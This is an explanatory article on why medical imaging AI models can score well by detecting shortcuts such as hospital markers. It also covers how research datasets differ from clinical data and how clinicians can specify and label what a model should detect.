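# Moving AI imaging models from research datasets into clinical use: checking that a model detects what clinicians intend

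## How an imaging model can score well while detecting the wrong thing

Medical imaging AI takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and estimates whether a disease is present. Most of it uses deep learning, in which a program derives rules for recognising the disease from a large collection of example images, rather than having developers write them. Developers then score the program by how well its output matches the recorded answers on images held back from training. Clinicians want the output to respond to the intended signal, meaning the finding or tissue change they have in mind. But a model can match the recorded answers very well while responding to the hospital, the scanner or a treatment the patient has already had, and clinicians can't tell from the score alone whether this is happening.

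### Learning from labelled images

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network, long the standard type of model for such images, passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of a condition such as pneumonia. That number depends on millions of adjustable weights, which are set during training.

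Each training image has a label, which is the answer the network is trained to give. Large collections hold too many images for doctors to label one by one, so a text-processing program often extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. The training procedure compares the network's output *p* with the label and computes a loss, which is −ln(*p*) if the label is positive and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is negative. For an image labelled as pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Because the procedure doesn't specify that the network should use the lungs, the network can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss.

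A network with millions of weights could memorise its training images, which is called overfitting. To detect this, developers split the images at random, for instance 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for a final test, keeping all images of one patient in the same part. A model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on the test set.

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets protects against memorising but little else. Suppose most pneumonia patients in a dataset were too ill to walk to the X-ray department, so they were X-rayed with a portable machine that prints a word in the corner of the image. The split puts this pattern in both sets in equal proportion, so a model that relies on the word will do well on both.

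*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have passed the first test, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More test images from the same source could not have shown which rule the network was using.

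### Scoring a model on ten patients

The usual measures are easiest to define on a small example. The ten patients below are invented.

| Patient | Model's score | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
| E | 0.40 | no |
| F | 0.30 | yes |
| G | 0.12 | no |
| H | 0.09 | no |
| I | 0.06 | no |
| J | 0.03 | no |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 4 in 10. The threshold is the score above which the model flags a patient. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves five of the six patients without pneumonia unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% but cuts specificity to 67%, and every choice of threshold involves this trade-off.

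The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the model's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-diseased one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each outrank all six patients without pneumonia, D outranks five and F outranks four, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair. Random scores give an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

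Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the observed rates. The four flagged patients have an average score of 0.75, and three of the four have pneumonia. The other six have an average score of 0.17, and one of the six has pneumonia, so the model is well calibrated. Halving every score would not change the ranking, so the AUC would still be 0.875. But the average predicted risk would be 20% in a group where 40% are ill, and the threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody.

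The share of flagged patients who actually have a disease depends on its prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a model applied to 1,000 outpatients, 10 of whom have pneumonia, would flag seven or eight of those 10 and about 165 people who do not have it.

### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended signal, and it may fail elsewhere. In their general account, Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the decision rule built on such a cue, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They classify decision rules by which images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcut rules work on both but fail on images that differ systematically from the training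 data. The intended rule works on all three sets.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, found that machine-learning researchers also use "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" loosely for the same problem. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was following the facial expressions of the people questioning it.) The survey also separates these misleading correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing mostly in front of water. Others come from how someone assembled the dataset, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on the waterbird pictures. The link between portable X-ray machines and severe illness is of the first kind, since any hospital X-rays very ill patients in bed.

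The term "confounder" is best reserved for a factor, such as hospital or age, that is linked to both the image and the label and so makes the two correlate even when the disease is not visible. A hospital affects its images through its scanners, its file processing and the markers its staff use, and it affects its labels through the kinds of patients it admits and the way its radiologists word their reports. In this example, the hospital is the confounder, and the shortcut is the visible trace it leaves in the image.

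Why a network learns to detect such a trace instead of the disease is only partly understood. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that common training methods tend to produce simple functions, and that the usual loss does little to make the network learn other features once a simple predictor works. A bright, sharp metal marker in the corner of an X-ray is easier to detect than early pneumonia, a faint haze that radiologists themselves disagree about. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting more data rarely solves the problem, because larger datasets have systematic biases of their own.

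### The pneumonia study of 2018

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) made the problem concrete for radiology. The team gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained the same network, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only to test the models on an outside hospital system.

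The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Part of the difference arose because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling rule, which was looser than those at the other two sites, also contributed. The program that processed its reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility.

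The AUCs came out as follows.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model scored 0.931 on pooled held-out patients, a standard test whose result a developer would have reported as the main finding. Yet the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's, hardly different from the models trained at one site alone. It would be odd for the pooled score to be well above the score at either site if the model were relying only on signs in the lungs.

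Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% in each case, and for 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

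### Working the hospital-only score by hand

The published counts are enough to calculate the AUC of a hypothetical model that scores patients only by hospital, giving every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one. That AUC shows how much of the 0.931 could come from the hospital alone.

1. Mount Sinai has 14,515 positive images out of 42,396, which leaves 27,881 negative. NIH has 1,353 positive out of 112,120, which leaves 110,767 negative. Together that makes 15,868 positives and 138,648 negatives.
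2. Draw one positive at random. It comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515/15,868 = 0.915, and from NIH with probability 0.085.
3. Draw one negative at random. It comes from NIH with probability 110,767/138,648 = 0.799, and from Mount Sinai with probability 0.201.
4. The ranking is right when the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH: 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
5. The two tie when both come from the same hospital: 0.915 × 0.201 = 0.184 for Mount Sinai and 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.068 for NIH, or 0.252 together. Ties count half, which gives 0.126.
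6. The ranking is wrong in the remaining 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017 of pairs, which add nothing.

The AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same trivial rule. Their figure is higher because they computed it on the test set, where a slightly larger share of Mount Sinai's images were positive than in the full collection (about 36%, inferred from the published accuracy figures).

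We can extend the paper's calculation by keeping the perfect sorting by hospital but replacing chance performance within each hospital with the joint model's actual performance there. This gives 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929, almost exactly the observed 0.931. So 0.931 is about what one would expect from a model that separates the hospitals nearly perfectly and has moderate skill within each.

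This agreement does not show that the model sorted so strictly, since Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients may also have looked sicker than healthy people at NIH. But we can estimate from the models' scores that the one trained on Mount Sinai alone correctly ordered about 89% of pairs with one image from each hospital, compared with about 98% for the joint model. The joint model barely improved within either hospital, where better reading of lungs should also have raised its scores.

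The loss function explains why a network would learn to identify the hospital an image came from. A network that predicted the overall rate of positive labels, 10.3%, for every image would have an average loss of 0.331 on these images. Predicting each hospital's own rate instead would reduce the loss by about a third, to 0.224, without using any pixels from the lungs.

This kind of arithmetic is only suggestive, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

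| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled internal test | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and outside scores agree. As the rates move apart in either direction, the internal score rises but the score at Indiana does not. This is by far the strongest evidence in the study that the network used the hospital an image came from, because the researchers varied the correlation themselves while keeping the overall rate and cohort sizes fixed. The internal rise is statistically clear. The apparent fall at Indiana is less certain because that site had only 39 positive images, and the confidence interval for the last row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for equal rates (0.645 to 0.819).

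Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error using portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected images by eye, after the network had already learned to distinguish the departments.

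### What the pneumonia case does not prove

Later accounts tend to overstate this result. Geirhos and colleagues write that the model made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but the scores within each hospital do not support that. Recognizing the hospital cannot help when every patient comes from the same one, yet the joint model still scored 0.805 and 0.733 in those tests, well above chance. Some of this performance may reflect the ward or the portable scanner, but the study gives no reason to attribute all of it to them. The study also does not show which cue the pneumonia model used, because a separate network was trained to identify the hospitals.

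Mixing the hospitals' images clearly inflated the internal figure, but the case does not show that it harmed the model. At Indiana the joint model scored 0.815, higher than either single-site model (0.725 and 0.756), though the intervals are wide because there were only 39 positive images. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of adding a second hospital's images, using four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. It measured accuracy in the worst-served group, for example diseased patients at one of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons. With the extra data, this accuracy almost always rose for an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often fell for pneumonia. All of these datasets had some correlation between hospital and disease, but as Compton and colleagues stress,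 a model will not necessarily use a correlation in its training data.

Other models do perform well on data from outside centres. *Screening and diagnosis of cardiovascular disease using artificial intelligence-enabled cardiac magnetic resonance imaging* describes a heart disease model that reached an AUC of 0.990 on 1,819 people from seven outside medical centres. In the pneumonia study, performance was significantly lower on outside data in three of five comparisons. The other two comparisons tested single-site models at Indiana, where the small number of cases would have hidden any drop that wasn't large.

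Even a respectable AUC at an outside hospital is weak evidence that a model is useful. To catch 38 of the 39 positive images at Indiana, the joint model had to flag about 2,900 negative ones. A good outside score also would not have shown that the model avoided shortcuts, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may score well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

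The pattern has turned up well beyond pneumonia. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings in photographs of moles among the cues, and *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* reports hospital-specific traces in lung cancer slides. The number of published models that share the problem is unknown. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

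## Why models stay in research, and how routine patients differ from research datasets

Partial counts suggest that few published imaging models are used to read patients' scans in routine care, though no full count exists. *Foundation models for brain imaging* (2026), a systematic review, covered 143 foundation models, which developers pre-train on a very large image collection and then adapt to many tasks. Human experts had evaluated only seven of them for usefulness in practice.

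*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI trials on the ClinicalTrials.gov register up to April 2026, of which 2,475 used imaging. Across all types of data, 38% of the trials tested a model on existing records and another 21% ran it on live patients without letting it influence their care, so about six in ten could not have changed anyone's treatment. These counts are rough, because language models did most of the sorting and the paper's summary and main text disagree on some percentages. They also exclude models that never reached a registered trial.

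By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 882 devices that use machine learning, 671 of them related to radiology, as Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues note in *Merlin* (2024). These figures do not show how many hospitals use the devices.

### From a published model to a working one

Some models can't leave research because of the terms on their data. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a brain-scan model trained on nearly a million examinations from the University of Michigan's health system. The terms allow only non-commercial academic and investigational use of the data, so a company could not use it to build a product without a new agreement. A hospital with permission to study stored scans also normally needs separate approval to test a model on live patients.

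A model also needs a supply of scans, which hospitals store in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A published model is often just a file of trained weights, with code that reads images from a researcher's folder. The code doesn't specify which of the day's new scans to open or where to send the results.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that supplies this connection. PACS-AI checks a hospital's archive for new examinations, usually every 60 seconds. It uses the information stored with each examination to select which models to run, copies the images to a local server and runs the models there. It then writes the results back to the archive, where clinicians can open them in their usual image viewer. The team has installed it at six Canadian hospitals.

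The detailed figures come from one of them, the Montreal Heart Institute, where three models analyze coronary angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how well the left side of the heart pumps, DeepRV does the same for the right side, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the software handled 413 examinations, which produced 607 jobs (one job is one model analyzing one examination). Of these, 515 finished and 92 failed, all because the examination contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram and the software stopped before running the model. Stopping was right because the model could have produced a plausible score from images it was never meant to analyze. The 15% failure rate therefore measures how well the software picked out suitable examinations and doesn't measure the accuracy of the models.

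Kadoury and colleagues also audited every model in their registry and found several incomplete. The software for reading heart ultrasound could not be built because parts were missing, including the one that recognises which view of the heart an image shows. Several models lacked their trained weights, and the information sheet for another listed the wrong type of scan. Complete models could still give different answers at different hospitals because image processing varies between versions of PyTorch, a common neural network library. The team now ships each model with ten benchmark examinations so that hospitals can check whether it reproduces the original predictions.

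The registry lists ten families of models, but only two individual models, CathEF and DeepRV, have completed prospective deployment, meaning use on new patients as they arrive. A third, which predicts whether throat cancer will recur, began an observational deployment in July 2026. Four of the six hospitals still use the platform mainly on stored scans.

Prospective testing is expensive even with the software in place. Each hospital needs its own network integration and graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory. Blankemeier and colleagues trained their whole CT model on a single 48 GB processor in about 160 hours, so a hospital may need similar hardware just to run models. Testing also requires patients whose true condition is known. The CathEF test enrolled 207 patients at two hospitals and compared the model's results with heart ultrasounds done within seven days, while the DeepRV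 test had 82 patients. The median trial in Rokach's count enrolled 193 people, which would include about two with the disease if 1% of patients had it.

Somebody also has to maintain the model after publication. Research grants usually pay for the study but not for maintenance, and the student who wrote the code may have left by the time a hospital asks for it. Without a named maintainer, nobody will supply the missing weights or notice that a software update has changed the predictions.

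Kadoury and colleagues conclude that infrastructure, not accuracy, is the main limit on clinical use. They built the infrastructure, and their figures don't fully support the claim. They report an AUC of 0.83 for DeepRV in the 82 prospective patients, all of whom had a severe type of heart attack. But they also list an AUC of 0.65 for this type of heart attack overall, and 0.55, barely above chance, when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. That artery supplies most of the right side of the heart, so the model does worst in the patients for whom clinicians have most reason to check that side.

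Clinicians rated 638 reports, only 15% of those returned, and gave positive ratings to 78% of them. The team warns that the 78% figure does not measure accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others. It also cautions that results from one centre may not apply elsewhere, and that it has shown only that deployment is feasible and that the models can separate ill patients from well ones. It has no evidence yet on whether patients do better.

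### What curation removes

A research dataset of coronary angiograms would normally leave out the examinations behind the 92 failed jobs. Researchers often discard images blurred by movement or cut off at the edge, because nobody can label them reliably. They may exclude patients with a missing lung, a metal implant or a badly curved spine. They may also drop scans from old machines because the resolution doesn't match the rest, and keep only one scan from a patient who has had ten. These choices are reasonable for a study, but the hospital will still send such scans to the model.

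Removing uncertain cases can directly raise a model's measured accuracy. Suppose two radiologists agree on 800 of 1,000 images and disagree on the other 200, and a later test settles the disputed cases. If the model is right on 95% of the clear images and 65% of the disputed ones, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 89%. Researchers who drop the disputed images will report 95%.

Even datasets that include every patient involve some selection. Blankemeier and colleagues collected consecutive abdominal CT examinations from one American medical centre. Each examination contained several series, or sets of images, and they kept only the series with the most slices. Of the series they kept, 97% were taken at the same stage after the injection of contrast dye. A hospital that wants to use the model has to pick the equivalent series automatically, which can go wrong. In Montreal, 19 of the 140 negative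 ratings included a complaint that a model had used the wrong series or confused left and right.

### Volunteers, clear cases and healthy controls

Selection also happens before anyone is scanned. The standard example is UK Biobank, a long-term health study that invited roughly 9.2 million people and recruited about half a million aged 40 to 69, a participation rate of 5.5%. In 2017, Anna Fry and colleagues found that these volunteers smoked less, were less often obese and reported fewer illnesses than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46.2% lower among men and 55.5% lower among women. A model that learns the appearance of a normal heart or brain from such volunteers may classify ordinary wear in a hospital's patients as disease.

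Other datasets contain only healthy people and patients with obvious, confirmed disease. This makes the task too easy, because clinicians have to tell the disease from other conditions that look like it. A model that separates advanced pneumonia from healthy lungs may still confuse early pneumonia with heart failure, which also makes the lungs look hazy.

Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in 1999 for medical tests in general. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the odds in someone without it. Studies that compared patients already known to have the disease with a separate control group reported ratios about three times as high as those from studies of ordinary clinical patients. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81. A third of that is 27, or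 a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. The factor of three is an average over many kinds of test, so the drop for any one imaging model could be much larger or smaller.

### The same model when the disease is rare

Research datasets often contain far more disease than a clinic does, because researchers need enough positive cases to train on. So the share of flagged patients who are ill, known as the positive predictive value, is usually lower in the clinic. The formula is:

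sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For 1,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it works out as follows.

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 500 | 990 |
| Of these, flagged | 50 | 99 |
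| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 450/500 = 90% | 9/108 = 8.3% |

Nine in ten of the model's flags would be right in the research setting, but at the clinic's 1% prevalence eleven in twelve would be wrong, even though the model and its AUC are unchanged. If sensitivity and specificity also fell to 84%, as in the calculation from Lijmer's figures, only about 5% of flagged patients would be ill. For half the flags in the clinic to be right with sensitivity still at 90%, specificity would have to reach 99.1%.

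A model with a low positive predictive value can still help rule out disease. Kadoury and colleagues report that 27.7% of DeepRV's positive results were correct, compared with 95.8% of its negative results. They conclude that it is better suited to ruling out a weak right heart than to diagnosing one. In the 1% example, only one of the 892 unflagged patients would be ill. But a high share of correct negatives is easy to achieve when a disease is rare, since a model that flagged nobody would be right about 990 of the 1,000 patients.

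### How far Merlin, Percival and Prima have got

Three recent models, Merlin, Percival and Prima, were trained on very large hospital collections. Blankemeier and colleagues give the figures for Merlin, and Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) gives those for Percival. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* gives the figures for Prima, a brain MRI model.

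| Model | Training data | Test | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 15,331 abdominal CTs from one medical centre | 5,137 CTs from the same centre and 44,098 from three others | Stored scans only |
| Percival | About 400,000 CTs from about 50,000 patients in one health system's biobank | Comparison with another model on diagnoses such as cirrhosis and pancreatic cancer | Preclinical; the team hopes to test it early in 2027 |
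| Prima | Over 220,000 MRI studies from one health system | 29,431 MRI studies in a one-year, system-wide study | Accuracy tested across a health system |

Prima's test comes closest to routine care, since it used a year of examinations from across a health system. The mean AUC over 52 diagnoses was 0.920. But AUC does not depend on prevalence, so clinicians can't tell from it what fraction of Prima's flags for a rare diagnosis would be correct.

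Merlin has had the most extensive testing at other hospitals, but the design of its main test inflates its score. Blankemeier and colleagues tested 30 findings, such as an enlarged spleen, using equal numbers of scans with and without each one. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. A coin toss scores about 0.5 on a balanced set, and Merlin averaged 0.741 at its own centre. A hypothetical model with 74% sensitivity and 74% specificity would score 0.74 on the balanced set, but only 0.22 if 5% of patients had the finding. Balancing the set makes the findings easier to compare, as intended, but a hospital can't use the score to predict how often the model's flags would be right.

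Percival's training set is large partly because it contains about eight scans per patient. Most people who have that many CTs are under long-term care, so the set probably over-represents serious illness. The patients had also joined a biobank, so some of the volunteer effect remains.

### Training on unselected hospital data

*Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) argues for training on every brain scan a health system has produced, rather than on a curated dataset, and presents NeuroVFM, a model trained this way. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2025) compares hospital archives to the internet text and images that made general-purpose AI possible. NeuroVFM learned from 566,915 examinations, while a comparable model, Neuro-SimCLR, learned from 44,958 scans pooled from 11 public datasets, according to *Do 3D Medical Foundation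 Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026). A hospital archive also includes the blurred images, old machines and odd anatomy that a curated dataset leaves out. The scans used for Neuro-VL go back to 1995.

The results so far are encouraging but don't isolate the benefit of skipping curation. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 16 of 17 groups of questions about brain scans. But Neuro-VL had trained on nearly a million private examinations, so its advantage could come from specialising or from the quantity of data. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that NeuroVFM's developers compared it with models trained on the same hospital data by other methods and with models trained on public internet data. A cleaner test would train the same network on curated and uncurated datasets of equal size.

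The main objection to using routine data is that they contain correlations specific to the hospital. The data reflect which patients doctors chose to scan, which machines they used and what treatment the patients had already received. Rokach makes the same point about whole health systems, where models trained there reflect the local scanners, coding practices and patterns of care. Including every scan preserves all of these correlations. Mount Sinai's X-rays in the pneumonia study also came from ordinary care and contained such correlations.

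Diagnosis codes can make this worse. Blankemeier and colleagues trained Merlin partly on the codes that doctors assigned during the same hospital visit, and they acknowledge that a code may not match anything visible in the scan. The most common group of codes in their test set was abdominal pain, which applied to 68% of cases. A scan may show a cause of pain but not the pain itself, so a network trained to predict the code may learn to use any sign of how the patient came to be scanned.

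Testing on later patients from the same hospital would not reveal whether a model depends on that hospital's habits. Zhao and colleagues reserved examinations from after July 2025 for their internal test and kept each patient's scans on one side of the split. This test shows whether Neuro-VL still works on newer scans, but the hospital's habits are mostly the same on both sides. They also tested it on 24 public datasets from 21 countries, which is a much harder test of whether it depends on Michigan's habits. But these datasets include research collections, such as one of brain tumours, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the model would perform on unselected patients at another hospital.

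Merlin's average F1 score fell from 0.741 at its own centre to 0.647 on outside data. On the outside data, it still did well on conspicuous findings, such as fluid around the lungs, but did worse on subtle ones, such as appendicitis. Compton and colleagues saw a similar contrast between an enlarged heart and pneumonia when they added images from a second hospital. Merlin's drop alone does not show that it relied on shortcuts, because the outside hospitals also differed in patient age, CT slice thickness, scanner manufacturer and how radiologists wrote reports.

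## Defining what the model is meant to detect

Testers can show that a model relies on the wrong cue only if someone has written down which cues are right. "Detects pneumothorax" is too vague for this. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, making the lung partly or wholly collapse. A hospital might want a model to find new cases in the emergency department, check whether a treated lung has re-expanded, or count last year's cases for an audit. These uses involve different patients, and a cue that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another.

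### Writing a testable statement

The statement below is an invented example for the emergency department.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Patient group | Adults having a frontal chest X-ray in the emergency department, with no chest drain in place |
| Point in the care pathway | Straight after the X-ray, before a radiologist has read it |
| Finding | Air between the lung and the chest wall, on either side |
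| Reference standard | Two chest radiologists reading the image separately, with a third settling disagreements, and a CT scan from the same day where there is one |
| Action that follows | The image moves to the top of the radiologist's reading list |
| Acceptable cues | The visible edge of the collapsed lung, the missing lung markings beyond it, a heart pushed to one side |
| Unacceptable cues | Chest drains and other tubes, text or markers on the image, the type of X-ray machine, the hospital |

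The patient group in the statement determines which images belong in the test set, and the reference standard determines which of them count as positive. Testers use the cue lists to decide what to look for in the data and what to alter in the images. The statement also needs a pass mark, such as 90% sensitivity in this patient group, because without one no result could count as a failure. Clinicians should agree on all of it before anyone sees the model's results, since it is tempting afterwards to define the finding as whatever the model detects well.

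It is easy to choose the wrong finding for a model to detect. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial chest X-ray model on breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines (catheters that end in a large vein near the heart). The model detected whether a tube was present with an AUC above 0.99. But clinicians take these X-rays to check whether the tube is in the right place, and the AUC for that was between 0.86 and 0.91. The researchers calculated the placement AUC only on patients who had the tube. Including patients without the tube would have raised it, because a model can easily avoid reporting a misplaced tube when there is no tube.

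The study is a good example of a specification, although it came from the company that sells the model. A radiologist and an intensive care specialist agreed on the definitions before labelling the images, and they could consult earlier and later images and any CT reports. The team also reported results by type of tube, which showed that the model was weakest on thin lines inserted through the arm.

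### Disease, label and decision

The disease is the patient's true condition, the label is the answer recorded in the dataset, and the decision is what a clinician should do next. Research papers often use one word, such as "pneumothorax", for all three. Four invented patients show how the three can differ.

| Patient | Air around the lung | Label from the report | Needs an urgent alert |
|---|---|---|---|
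| New collapse, untreated | yes | yes | yes |
| Drain in place, lung still partly collapsed | yes | yes | no |
| Drain in place, lung re-expanded, report mentions the earlier pneumothorax | no | yes | no |
| Small untreated collapse that the radiologist missed | yes | no | yes |

A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would flag the first three patients, only one of whom needs the alert, and miss the fourth, who also needs it. Better training can't fix this, because the model would already be doing what its loss function rewards. The developers would have to change the labels or choose different patients.

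### Errors in labels taken from reports

Some label errors occur simply because the labelling program misreads the radiologist's report. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces the report of a lymphoma patient with a fever, whose doctors had requested an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the image as pneumonia.

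Newer language models make fewer of these mistakes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time across 18 abnormalities, but agreement was much lower for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4%.

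The 79.4% agreement on lymph node labels overstates how well the two sets match, because some labels will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For lymphadenopathy it was 0.309, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. Radiologists reviewed disputed lymph node labels and sided with GPT-5.4 on 91 of the 99 they could settle. Some of the original labels appeared to count any mention of a small lymph node as disease. The dataset needed a clearer rule for how large a node has to be, so the problem was more in the specification than in the software.

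Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that a label can also match the report but not the image. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured this gap on 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, the reports counted as negative for 59% of the findings marked on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings in the reports.

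Neither set of labels is simply the correct one, because the radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history and the people labelling the image did not. A white patch on the lung could be infection, fluid or blood. A radiologist who knows the history may call it consolidation, meaning that something has filled the air spaces, but may choose the broader label "lung opacity" without that history. A model trained on reports therefore has to predict some judgements that the image alone can't support, much as Merlin does with its diagnosis codes.

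People can agree closely on what a report says even when the report matches the image poorly. For consolidation, the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on what the reports said (kappa 0.94), but the reports agreed poorly with the images (about 0.22). Labels also depend on which section of the report they come from. In a second set of X-rays, from a public American dataset, Fytas and colleagues labelled the detailed findings and the closing summary separately, and the average kappa between the two was only 0.31.

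These differences can change which model ranks highest. Fytas and colleagues ranked the same models against both kinds of label. For fluid around the lungs, which is fairly easy to see, the rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.96). For atelectasis, where part of the lung has lost its air, the rankings of one family of fine-tuned models were almost unrelated (0.21). That family included several of the best performers, so a hospital choosing among them could choose a different model depending on who made the labels.

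Asking more radiologists to read the image helps only up to a point. Five radiologists independently labelled the 500 test images in *CheXpert*, another public chest X-ray dataset. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five agreed that atelectasis was present in 32 images and absent in 200, so more than half the images had at least one dissenter. For findings like this, a CT scan or the patient's later course is a better reference standard than a vote. Where neither exists, the specification should include a rule for disputed images, since dropping them raises the measured accuracy.

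### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

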